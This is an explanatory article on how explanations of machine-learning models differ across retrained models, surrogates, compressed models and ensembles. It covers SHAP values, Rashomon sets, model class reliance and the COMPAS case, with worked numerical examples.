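# Comparing explanations across models: surrogates, compressed models and ensembles

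## What comparing explanations across models means

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past cases, such as loans whose outcome a bank already knows, and then applies to new ones. An explanation of the model identifies the inputs that drive its predictions. Quite different functions often fit the same cases about equally well, so an explanation of one may describe a pattern in the data or only the function that one training run happened to produce. Comparing explanations across models is a way to find out which. An analyst obtains several models for the same task, explains each in the same way, and looks at where the explanations agree and where they differ.

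### Black boxes and feature attributions

A black box is a model whose workings are secret or too complex to understand. A lender's private scoring formula is a black box to the applicant, even if it is simple. A deep neural network is a black box even to engineers who have all its weights, because there are too many to follow. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and forests of such trees an F, although the forests predicted better.

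A feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each input feature a number for its contribution. The most common kind is the SHAP value, which averages a feature's effect over all possible orders of adding the features. Suppose a bank's model has only two inputs, income and existing debt, and puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20 per cent and one particular applicant's at 40. SHAP values divide the 20-point difference between the two inputs. With only this applicant's income filled in, the model's expected prediction is 30 per cent; with only the debt filled in, it is 24. Adding income first credits each input with 10 points. Adding debt first credits debt with 4 and income with 16. The averages are 13 points for income and 7 for debt, which sum to 20.

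Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the general rule as

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ]

where M is the number of features, R runs over the possible orders, S_R is the set of features that come before feature i in that order, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S have known values. For a linear model with independent features the sum collapses to φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ): the coefficient times the distance of the applicant's value from the average.

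### Surrogates, compressed models and ensembles

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the basic ways to explain a deep network. When used this way, the student is a "white-box" model, designed to be readable, and people inspect it for the rules or features behind the teacher's outputs. A readable student, such as a small tree or a sum of one curve per feature, is called a surrogate. Findings from the surrogate apply to the teacher only as far as the two models' outputs match, and the degree of match is called the surrogate's fidelity.

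Compression reduces the memory or time needed to run a model. Pruning removes parts of the model, quantisation stores its numbers less precisely, and distillation can also be used, with a smaller network as the student. The compressed model usually remains a black box, because compression is not meant to make it easier to understand.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, its members, into one prediction. In bagging, the analyst draws a random resample of the training cases, fits a member to it, repeats this many times, and averages the members' predictions or takes a vote. A random forest is a bagged set of trees that also restricts each split to a few randomly picked features. Boosting instead trains its members in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

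### Two features that are always equal

The basic difficulty already appears with two features. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1 equally often, and let them be equal in every recorded case. Three models then predict identically on all the data.

| Model | Output when both are 0 | Output when both are 1 | Output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 (never occurs) | Credit, x₁ : x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 : 0 |
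| g = x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 : 1 |
| h = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ : ½ |

Accuracy tests on these data cannot distinguish the three models, even with more data of the same kind. Yet each division of credit is correct for its own model, since f ignores x₂ and g ignores x₁. Someone who trained only f would report that x₁ is the feature that matters.

Breiman met nearly this situation in the records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables. Diaconis and Efron had repeated the selection of important variables on 500 random resamples of the records. None of the four variables from an earlier analysis was selected in more than 60 per cent of the resamples, and Diaconis and Efron concluded that nobody should take those variables too seriously. Breiman's random forest singled out variables 12 and 17. Either one alone gave a test error of 14.3 per cent, and using both did no better. The two were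 highly correlated, so a model that had one gained almost nothing from the other, and the selections in the resamples were split between them. Diaconis and Efron had taken the low counts as a sign of weak variables, but the counts were low partly because the variables duplicated information.

In the same essay, Breiman named the wider phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. Of the roughly 140,000 possible sets, many generally come within 1 per cent of the lowest error. Breiman prints three sample equations; the first and third share one variable, and the second shares none with either. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions, which had about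 equal test error but each gave a different picture of the data.

Later writers often use the name more narrowly. In *Can we Agree?* (2023), it refers to near-optimal models that make similar predictions on the same input but show different feature importances, as f and g do. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) expects the effect to be strongest where outcomes are noisy, as with ozone levels or traffic breakdowns, and weaker where the input determines the answer, as with whether a photograph contains a chair. Accuracy alone cannot justify choosing one such model over another, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, and it cannot justify choosing one explanation over another either.

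### Explaining the model and explaining the data

The credit column in the table depends on how SHAP handles unknown features. A SHAP value is calculated from the model's expected output when some features are unknown, and there are two ways to fill those in. The marginal (or interventional) method draws them from their overall distribution and ignores what the known features imply about them. The conditional (or observational) method draws them from cases that match the known features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) traces much of the confusion in the field to choices like this one, which can give one model several Shapley values even though Shapley's formula is unique.

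Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the marginal and conditional rules for f = x₁, a function that does not depend on x₂. When both features are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the features share a credit of ½. Under the marginal rule, learning x₂ never changes the expected output, so x₂ gets 0. Under the conditional rule, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1 too, which raises the expected output from ½ to 1. The gain from learning x₂ is therefore ½ when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ a credit of ¼, half of the total.

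The same calculation also gives ¼ and ¼ for g and for h. All three models therefore have the same conditional SHAP values, because the conditional rule evaluates them only on cases that occur, where their outputs are identical. The marginal rule also evaluates them at points such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where their outputs differ.

Janzing and colleagues regard the conditional result as simply a mistake. They argue that an attribution describes a technical system whose inputs cause its output, so an input with no effect on the output should get no credit. Critics of the marginal rule usually object that it evaluates the model on impossible cases. Chen and colleagues argue that each rule is right for its own purpose, and they support this with two experiments. In one, a bank uses a logistic regression to predict default, and each applicant may reset features to the average in the order of their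 SHAP values. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than the conditional one. For a linear model, this follows almost directly from the definition, since a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change that resetting it produces, but that change is also what a refused applicant wants to know. In the other experiment, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit across groups of correlated genes, even where the fitted model used only a few of them.

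One explanation can be true to the deployed model and another true to the data, and the same disagreement matters differently for each. If the bank has deployed f, the existence of g is no evidence against the statement that x₁ drove the refusal. An applicant who changes x₁ alone will get a different answer from f, but would still have been refused under g. For a biologist who wants to know which of two genes matters, the conflict between f and g shows that the data do not separate the genes. A report that names only one of them is wrong, even though it describes its model perfectly. Much of the apparent dispute over whether disagreement discredits explanations arises because people don't state whether they want to explain the model or the data.

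### Robustness, generalisability and hidden bias

A comparison across models can serve three different questions, and a good answer to one of them may be no answer to the others.

Robustness asks whether an explanation survives retraining. It matters even to someone who cares only about the deployed model, because organisations retrain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, describe a credit model with two strongly correlated inputs, annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Across 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, they write, income can come out as the top factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half, so that the reason a lender gives for a refusal depends on the seed. Measured results are less stark and vary with the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight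 Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features over 190 pairs of seeds. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the rankings agreed at 0.92 for a linear model and at 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles, whose many near-zero features swap places freely at the bottom of the list. (The word has a second meaning that a reader will meet: Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, call an explanation method robust if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs, with the model left alone.)

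An explanation is generalisable if it describes the data and continues to hold for new cases. Stability under retraining does not guarantee this. If every sick patient in a data set went through the same scanner, ten separately trained networks may all rely on the scanner's mark, agree closely, and fail at the next hospital. Explanations from weak models can also mislead. In Breiman's hepatitis records, predicting that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6 per cent, compared with 17.4 for a logistic regression and 12.3 for the forest. The regression's coefficients ranked variables 7 and 11 as important, but a logistic regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9 per cent, worse than using no model at all. Disagreement between explanations can give early warning of errors. The conflict between f and g has no consequences until a case arrives with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, when one of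 the two models will be wrong.

Checking for hidden bias means asking whether the model uses something it should not. Let x₂ in the example be membership of a protected group and x₁ a postcode that matches it exactly. Model f does not use the protected feature, so its marginal SHAP value for that feature is zero, yet it gives every person the same prediction as g. A zero attribution therefore shows that the feature is absent from the formula, but not that people are treated any differently as a result. Chen and colleagues show a milder version with American health-survey data on 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to four features and left out body mass index. The marginal SHAP value for the index was zero, but the conditional value was not, because waist circumference and the other inputs carry some of the same information. They suggest using conditional values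 to detect stand-ins for excluded sensitive features, and add that a simple check of correlations would also find them.

### Four kinds of comparison

What a difference between two explanations can show depends on what the analyst changed between the two models and what stayed put.

| Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box and surrogate | The form of the model, from unreadable to readable | The cases, and the black box's outputs as the training target | Where outputs differ, the surrogate does not speak for the black box; where they match, the two forms divide the credit differently |
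| Original and compressed version | Size or numerical precision | The task and, for pruning and quantisation, the trained model that compression starts from | Compression changed what the model relies on, possibly with no loss of accuracy |
| Ensemble members | In bagging, the resample each member saw; in boosting, the errors each member has to correct | The data set and the learning algorithm | In bagging, the explanation depends on which cases were in the sample; in boosting, little by itself, since the members have different jobs |
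| Independently trained models | The random seed, or the model class (linear, trees, neural network) | The data, the task and, roughly, the accuracy | The data and the accuracy do not settle the explanation |

The last row covers two experiments of unequal strength. In the freight study, different types of model agreed much less than the seed results would suggest. After averaging over seeds, the top-five lists of two model types had a mean overlap of 0.44 (shared features divided by all the distinct features in both lists), or about three shared features out of five, and the worst pair shared one. Test accuracies differed by up to four percentage points, so the weaker models may explain some of the disagreement. A seed also controls several sources of randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools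 of 100 networks and varied the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout (randomly switching off units during training) one at a time. On tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the least agreement about the most important features.

Apicella and colleagues also compare attributions only between networks that predict the same class for the same input. This restriction is worth applying to every row of the table, because two models that reach different decisions about an applicant should have different explanations. Counting such cases as instability mixes differences in the decision with differences in the reasons for it.

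The explanation method has to stay fixed as well. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, separates studies that apply several methods to one model from studies that apply one method to several models, and it is easy to mix the two by accident. Vascotto and colleagues, for instance, explain a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network, each with a method made for that type of model. This design may be reasonable for their purpose, which is to average the results. But when two of those explanations conflict, nobody can tell how much of the conflict comes from the models and how much from the methods.

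## Choosing the models to compare

After fixing the explanation method, an analyst still has to decide what to vary between the models, how much accuracy a model can lose and still be included, and how many models to train. Each decision depends on the question the analyst wants to answer.

### What to vary

The easiest change is to retrain the model with a new random seed. An analyst can also retrain on a different sample of cases, change settings such as the tree depth or the features included, or switch to another model class.

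| What varies | Question it addresses | What agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Robustness: would another run on the same data give the same explanation? | Whether the explanation depends on the particular cases |
| Sample of cases | Robustness to retraining on fresh data, and a first test of generalisability | Faults that every sample shares, such as the hospital scanner's mark |
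| Settings | Generalisability: does the finding depend on the analyst's choices? | Whether another kind of model would find a different pattern |
| Model class | Generalisability, in a more demanding form | Faults in the data themselves |

To learn whether a neural network's explanation will survive ordinary retraining, the analyst should vary the starting weights, data order and dropout together, because ordinary retraining varies them all. Apicella and colleagues found that, in most of their settings, varying everything gave results close to those from varying the starting weights alone. They recommend recording the random state of each source separately, along with the software and hardware, since a single seed may not be enough to reproduce a run.

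To check a black box for hidden bias, the analyst trains models to predict its own scores, then estimates how heavily any good model could depend on the suspect feature. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to score the risk of reoffending. The method requires a precise definition of a good model.

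### The Rashomon set and the accuracy margin

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose loss is within a margin ε of the best:

R(ε) = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the model class, L(f) is the loss of model f (its error rate, for example), and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. In practice f* is unknown, because the true loss is an average over all possible cases. Fisher and colleagues therefore measure the margin from a reference model chosen in advance, which could be a rule already in use. If the reference is worse than f*, the set only gets larger, so it still contains every model within the margin of f*.

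Many authors use a relative margin instead, L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L(f*). *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* gives 5 per cent as an example. If the best model has an error rate of 10 per cent, an absolute margin of 0.05 allows error rates up to 15 per cent, while a relative margin of 0.05 allows them only up to 10.5 per cent. A third version keeps every model with at least 95 per cent of the best accuracy, which here allows error rates up to 14.5 per cent. Readers therefore need the formula as well as ε to know how good the models are.

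No rule fixes ε. The choice depends partly on how much accuracy the organisation would give up for a model it preferred on other grounds, and partly on noise in the measured error. With 1,000 test cases and a 10 per cent error rate, the standard error is nearly one percentage point, so small gaps between models may be due to chance. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder*, a study of adults in Indian informal settlements, used DeLong's test, which checks whether two models differ in how well they rank cases by risk. Several tree-based models were not always distinguishable from the best one, so the study compared SHAP rankings across the top three. With a small test set, however, this approach can also admit mediocre models, because the test cannot distinguish them from good ones.

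For sparse decision trees (trees with few leaves), a theorem relates the relative margin ε to changes in the training data. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows that when an analyst removes any k of the n training cases, the new best tree is certain to be in the original Rashomon set if ε is at least 2k/(n × L*). Here L* is the original best tree's loss, including a penalty for its leaves. If L* is 0.30, a margin of 0.02/0.30, or about 7 per cent, is enough to include the best tree after the removal of any 1 per cent of the cases.

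Fisher and colleagues set the margin ε to a tenth of the cross-validated loss, which is estimated on cases held out of training in turn. This choice is only a convention. Repeating the comparison over a range of margins is safer because it shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. Apicella and colleagues did this with ten margins from 0.001 to 0.03, measured in accuracy.

The data used to measure the loss also matter. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) defines its set on validation cases that the models did not train on. If the analyst measures loss on the training cases, an overfitted model can enter the set by memorising them.

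### How many models are enough

Apicella and colleagues tested how the number of trained networks affects the estimated fraction that falls within the margin. They resampled repeatedly from their pools of 100 networks and found that the estimate's median standard deviation was 0.097 with 10 networks, 0.046 with 50 and 0.032 with 100. They warn that 100 may not be enough for other data, models or measures. The fraction also does not measure how much the networks disagree. On their tabular data, changing the order of the training cases produced large sets of networks within the margin whose predictions mostly agreed, while changing the starting weights produced smaller sets that disagreed more.

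The number of models needed depends on what the analyst wants to find. Estimating an average takes fairly few models, but finding a rare kind of model takes more. Suppose 5 per cent of good training runs produce a model that ignores income. The chance that none of B independent runs produces such a model is 0.95^B. With 10 runs this is 60 per cent, so the analyst will probably not find one. It takes 59 runs to bring the chance below 5 per cent. Agreement among ten models is therefore good evidence of how good models usually behave, but only weak evidence that there are no exceptions.

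### Model reliance and model class reliance

To describe a whole set of models, Fisher and colleagues first define how much one model depends on a feature. They scramble the feature by giving each case the value that belongs to another case, and divide the resulting loss by the normal one:

MR(f) = loss of f with the feature scrambled / normal loss of f

A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. The idea comes from Breiman's importance measure for random forests, which shuffles the feature once at random. Fisher and colleagues instead average over all pairs of different cases. They define model class reliance as the smallest and largest values of model reliance over the Rashomon set.

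A small example uses the two equal features from the previous section, but the outcome now equals their shared value in only 90 per cent of cases. The loss is squared error, and the class contains only f, g and h.

| Model | Normal loss | Loss with x₁ scrambled | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| g = x₂ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
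| h = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 5 |
| Range over the set | | | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 5 |

For h, a scrambled x₁ still matches x₂ half the time, and the loss in those cases stays at 0.10. When they differ, h outputs ½, which is off by ½ whatever the outcome, so the squared error is 0.25. The average loss is 0.175. In the last column, the analyst scrambles x₁ and x₂ together, so they still match each other but no longer match the outcome.

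The ranges show that a good model needs the pair but not x₁ in particular, a distinction that a single model would not reveal. A feature with a high minimum is important in every good model, and one with a low maximum can be dropped with little loss of performance. A wide range means that the feature's importance depends on the model. When features are strongly correlated, it is worth calculating the range for the group as well as for each feature.

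Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles x₁ only among cases with the same x₂. In this example it gives 1 for all three models, because x₁ holds no information that x₂ lacks. It suits questions such as whether wealth helps predict promotion once age is known, but matching cases are hard to find when there are many features.

For COMPAS, they used records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and a flexible class of kernel models, which predict from a case's similarity to earlier cases. They used 500 defendants to choose the reference model and the margin, and calculated the ranges on the other 2,873. Model class reliance ran from 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and from 1.77 to 3.61 for age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. Scrambling race and sex therefore raised squared error by at most 56 per cent for any model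 in the set, while scrambling the other three variables raised it by at least 77 per cent for every model.

To apply these ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues had to assume that their class contains at least one good model that depends on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, either directly or through unmeasured stand-ins. Nobody outside the company can check this assumption. Prior offences may also be a stand-in for race, as they acknowledge, so a low reliance on race does not rule out indirect dependence on it through prior offences.

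A simulation in the same paper shows why retraining one kind of model on new samples may not be enough. Fisher and colleagues fitted linear models to data with a curved relationship and tried to estimate how much the true function relies on each feature. The usual approach retrains the model on 500 resamples and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as an interval. These intervals began to miss the true value when the curvature was moderate. Intervals based on all near-optimal linear models still covered it at that point, but they were typically two to four times as wide. Both approaches failed when the curvature was stronger. Larger samples generally made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

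### Listing every good sparse tree

To find the smallest and largest reliance exactly, an analyst needs every model in the set. Xin and colleagues made it possible to find them all for sparse decision trees with an algorithm called TreeFARMS. Checking every tree individually is infeasible because ten yes-or-no features and a maximum depth of four allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees. TreeFARMS avoids checking most of them by proving that whole families of trees cannot belong to the set.

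The method scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and first finds the best possible score with an existing algorithm. If that score is 0.30 and the relative margin is 5 per cent, the cut-off is 0.315. The method then grows trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the lowest score the tree could reach, assuming every unfinished leaf classifies all its cases correctly. Suppose λ is 0.01, an unfinished tree has four leaves, and the finished leaves misclassify 28 per cent of all cases. The tree's score cannot fall below 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32, which is above the cut-off, so the method discards it and every tree that could grow from it. The bound is tighter when some cases have identical features but different outcomes, because no tree can classify all of them correctly.

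The full set can also be hard to store. On the COMPAS records, with λ at 0.005 and a margin of 15 per cent, it contains about 10¹² trees. But error rates can take only about as many values as there are cases, so huge numbers of subtrees have the same score. TreeFARMS stores these subtrees in groups and combines the groups when needed. If the full set still does not fit in memory, the analyst can draw trees from it at random. A quarter of the trees was usually enough to recover the range of model reliance.

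In survey data on who would accept a coupon for a bar, the exact ranges showed that two features recording how often a person goes to bars had the highest minimum and the highest maximum reliance. An analyst can therefore say that they are the most important features for every good sparse tree, not just for one.

The number of trees is a poor guide to the number of different explanations. If the outcome is 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, a tree can split on either feature first and make the same predictions. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) reports that a substantial number of the trees TreeFARMS lists have identical logic in this sense. These trees also have identical SHAP values, and a reader will see a conflict between them only if they treat the feature in the first split as the most important.

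A newer algorithm, SORTD, lists the trees from best to worst, so the analyst can stop at a chosen number without guessing ε. According to *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), it is up to 100 times as fast as TreeFARMS. Listing the full set is still infeasible for deep trees and large data sets, because finding even one optimal tree is a hard problem.

### Sampling neural networks

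Complete listing works for few other classes of model. Iin (2025), in *VAR*, names generalised additive models (sums of one curve per feature) as one of them, and notes that researchers have only incomplete samples for rule lists and neural networks. A network's weights are continuous, so there is no finite list to work through, and nobody has a practical way to prove that a whole region of weights contains no good network. Analysts therefore train many networks and keep those within the margin. Apicella and colleagues call the result an empirical Rashomon set, and stress that it contains only the near-optimal networks that their training procedure can reach.

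The trees give some idea of how much sampling can miss, because their full set is available for comparison. On one small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ distinct trees in 46 seconds. A Bayesian sampling method found 488 in the same time, and retraining on subsets of the data found around 20,000. Most of the trees these two methods found were not good enough to be in the set. Networks may behave differently, but there is no reason to assume that a hundred seeds cover the possibilities.

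Every sampled range is therefore either too narrow or exactly right. Finding a good model with a reliance of 3 shows that the maximum is at least 3, but failing to find a higher value doesn't rule one out. An analyst can improve on random seeds by deliberately searching for extreme models, most simply by retraining without the feature. If the retrained model is still within the margin, it is a good model with a reliance of exactly 1, so the feature is dispensable and no further sampling is needed to show it.

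### Members of a bagged ensemble

Training a single random forest seems to provide hundreds of models, one per tree, but whether these trees can serve as a comparison depends on how they relate to the forest's output.

If the forest averages its trees, its SHAP values are the averages of theirs. The reason lies in the SHAP formula, which uses the model's expected outputs v(S). The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, and the rest of the formula only adds, subtracts and divides by a constant. For a forest F of B trees f₁ to f_B,

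φᵢ(F) = (1/B) Σ_b φᵢ(f_b)

Suppose a forest averages three trees, and each tree predicts a risk 20 points above average for the same refused applicant. The share of those points attributed to income is 20 in the first tree, 5 in the second and 14 in the third, and the rest (0, 15 and 6) is attributed to debt. For the forest, the attributions average to 13 points for income and 7 for debt. Each tree's values are needed to see how much the trees differ, because the averages hide it.

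The rule holds only if every tree treats unknown features the same way, and it applies only to the averaged output. If the forest takes a vote, the rule holds for the share of votes but not for the winning class, because a small change in the share may or may not change the class.

Model reliance does not average in this way, because the ensemble's loss is not a simple sum of its members' losses. In the example, h is the average of f and g, whose reliances on x₁ are 5 and 1. The mean of those reliances is 3, but h's reliance is 1.75. The traditional importance score for random forests scrambles the feature separately for each tree and then combines the results, whereas Fisher and colleagues scramble it once for the whole forest. Two analysts can therefore correctly report different importances for the same forest.

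### Why single trees overstate the forest's instability

The trees' spread shows how much an explanation can move when the resample changes, but the forest itself moves much less. Let σ² be the variance of one tree's SHAP value for a feature when the analyst draws a new data set and a new resample each time. Let ρ be the correlation between two trees in the same forest. The variance of an average of B trees is

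ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

This comes from adding B variances of σ² and B(B − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing the sum by B². With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.3 and B = 100, the result is 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307.

Trees in one forest are correlated because they come from the same data set, and ρσ² is the variance due to that data set. The remaining (1 − ρ)σ² comes from random resampling and the random choice of features at each split. Averaging shrinks only this second part, so even a million trees would leave a variance of 0.3.

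| What the analyst retrains | Cases | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | Fresh data set | 1 | 1 |
| One tree | Same data set, new seed | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| Forest of 100 trees | Fresh data set | 0.307 | 0.55 |
| Forest of 100 trees | Same data set, new seed | 0.007 | 0.08 |

The trees within a single forest vary with a standard deviation of about 0.84. This overstates the instability of the forest as a whole tenfold if it will be retrained on the same data, and by about half if it will be retrained on new data. Retraining the forest with different seeds gives a standard deviation of 0.08, but this leaves out nearly all of the variation that new data would bring. To estimate that variation, the analyst has to resample the data and retrain the whole forest each time.

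Averaging also does not remove the need to choose a model. Breiman suggested that combining many good models could resolve the ambiguity among them. Fisher and colleagues reply that the same ambiguity may remain among ensembles, because many different ensembles may fit the data equally well.

### Members of a boosted ensemble

Boosted trees are not rivals. Each one fits the errors of those before it, so its explanation covers only what they left over.

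Suppose the true risk of default is 10 per cent for applicants with high income and low debt. Low income adds 20 percentage points and high debt adds 10. The four possible groups are equally large, so the average risk is 25 per cent. The first tree is limited to one split and splits on income, because that removes more error than splitting on debt. It predicts 15 per cent for high income and 35 per cent for low income. These predictions are 5 points too high for applicants with low debt and 5 points too low for those with high debt. The second tree splits on debt, subtracting 5 points for low debt and adding 5 for high debt, so the two trees together give the true risk for every group.

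For an applicant with low income and high debt, the first tree credits income with 10 points and debt with none. The second credits debt with 5 and income with none. As rival explanations they would be in complete conflict, yet both are parts of one account: the model predicts 40 per cent, 15 points above average, with 10 points from income and 5 from debt. SHAP values add up over the trees here just as the outputs do. (For classification, the outputs usually add up on the scale of log-odds, so the SHAP values do so on that scale too.)

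An ensemble member can count as a rival only if it belongs to the Rashomon set. Used alone, the second tree predicts a risk of −5 or +5 per cent, so its error is far outside any sensible margin. Single trees from a random forest each attempt the whole task, but they can also fail the test. In one comparison by Xin and colleagues, only 196 of 767 distinct forest trees were good enough to be in the Rashomon set of sparse trees.

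To compare boosted models, the analyst must therefore retrain the whole sequence. Spieker and colleagues did so for a driving task in which the model has to identify the road user that caused a car's action. They trained 100 boosted models, each with its own random selection of features and cases. All performed within 2 per cent of the best, so they all passed a 5 per cent margin. Of 116 graph neural networks trained for the same task, only 32 passed their own 5 per cent margin. An analyst who needs a certain number of models has to allow for such losses when deciding how many to train.

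### Where the choice goes wrong

A margin that is too wide lets in worse models, and their explanations differ partly because they are worse. In one example from *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025), the average test accuracy of the models in the set rose until the margin, ε, reached 0.016 and then fell. The paper suggests fitting the models on one part of the training data and choosing the margin on the rest. It recommends erring slightly on the wide side, but its purpose is to select which cases people should label next. A study of disagreement among equally good models should err on the narrow side.

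However, a narrow margin may exclude entire model classes. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied a relative margin of 15 per cent to two data sets. For Californian house prices, all 16 qualifying models were boosted trees, so no comparison across classes was possible. For wine quality, 11 of the 27 qualifying models were boosted and 16 came from random forests or a close relative, which allowed a comparison. Widening the margin until a linear model qualifies would not solve the problem, since the linear model would be clearly worse at predicting house prices.

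The wrong loss can mislead an analyst as much as the wrong margin. When one outcome is much more common than the other, a model that always predicts the common one can be highly accurate. Xin and colleagues show a case where the best-scoring sparse tree is a single leaf that gives everyone the same answer. That tree uses no features, so the minimum reliance is 1 for every feature, and the analyst might conclude that none of them is needed. A tree with six leaves scored better on balanced accuracy, which gives the two outcomes equal weight.

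Finally, changing the seed may not change the model. Ordinary logistic regression has a single best solution, and boosting that uses all cases and all features at every step usually builds the same trees each time. Twenty runs then produce twenty copies of one model, so their agreement is not evidence of robustness. To check for copies, the analyst should compare the fitted parameters or the predictions on scrambled cases. Comparing predictions on the recorded cases is not enough, because different models, such as f, g and h, can predict identically there. If the runs are copies, resampling the data can produce different models. Randomly selecting features and cases during boosting can too, but it changes the training procedure, so the results apply to the deployed model only if it was trained with the same procedure.

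## Distilling a black box into a readable surrogate

An analyst sometimes has only one black box to study, and training more models of the same kind would just produce more black boxes. Distillation provides a readable model to compare with the original. The conclusions the analyst can draw about the black box depend on how closely the two models match, and for which people.

### How to distil a black box

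The analyst first chooses the inputs to send to the black box. These are usually real cases, preferably ones that the black box did not train on and so cannot have memorised. Artificial cases are easy to generate, but many combine features in ways that never occur, and a small surrogate that uses some of its few splits on them has fewer left for real cases. However, if two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real cases, only an artificial case, such as one with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, can show which of them the black box uses.

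The next step is to collect the black box's scores as well as its yes-or-no decisions. In the lending example from the previous section, the risk of default is 10 or 20 per cent for applicants with high income, depending on their debt, and 30 or 40 per cent for those with low income. If the bank refuses anyone above 25 per cent, it refuses everyone with low income and accepts everyone with high income. A surrogate trained on these decisions would leave out debt, while one trained on the scores would include the effects of both income and debt. If the bank reveals only its decisions, the analyst can still fit a surrogate, but the score may depend on features that the surrogate leaves out.

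The analyst then fits the surrogate, usually by minimising the average squared difference between its output and the black box's score. Limiting the surrogate's size, for example to ten leaves, keeps it readable.

To test fidelity, the analyst compares the two models on cases that neither has trained on. For decisions, the simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree. For scores, it is

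R² = 1 − Σ(F(x) − G(x))² / Σ(F(x) − F̄)²

where F(x) is the black box's score, G(x) is the surrogate's, and F̄ is the black box's average score. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always giving the average. The share of matching decisions has no such built-in baseline. If a bank refuses 5 per cent of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everyone has a fidelity of 95 per cent and explains nothing.

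The analyst also needs to run the same test within subgroups, because an average can hide a group for which the surrogate is badly wrong. Finally, the analyst refits the surrogate on new samples, keeping the black box fixed, to check whether the surrogate's structure is stable.

### From TREPAN to additive surrogates

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which distils a neural network into a decision tree. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because each split divides the remaining cases. TREPAN generates new inputs for branches with few cases and has the network label them, so every split is based on enough data.

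Domingos (1997), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Examples via Multiple Models*, applied the idea to a bagged ensemble. His method, combined multiple models, trains many rule sets on resamples, uses their joint vote to label a large number of generated cases, and then learns one rule set from those cases and the original data. He aimed to keep most of bagging's accuracy gain in a form people could still read.

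*Model Compression* (Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) used the same labelling method to get a faster model, with a small neural network as the student. The student was no easier to read than the teacher, but the paper made distillation a general technique.

For surrogates, researchers had mostly used trees until Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, tried additive models. Their surrogate has the form

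G(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_p(x_p)

where each h is a curve for one feature, and the fitting procedure chooses all the curves together to minimise the squared gap from the black box. A reader can look at one curve at a time. An additive model cannot represent an interaction, such as an hour of the day that matters only on working days, unless the analyst adds terms for pairs of features.

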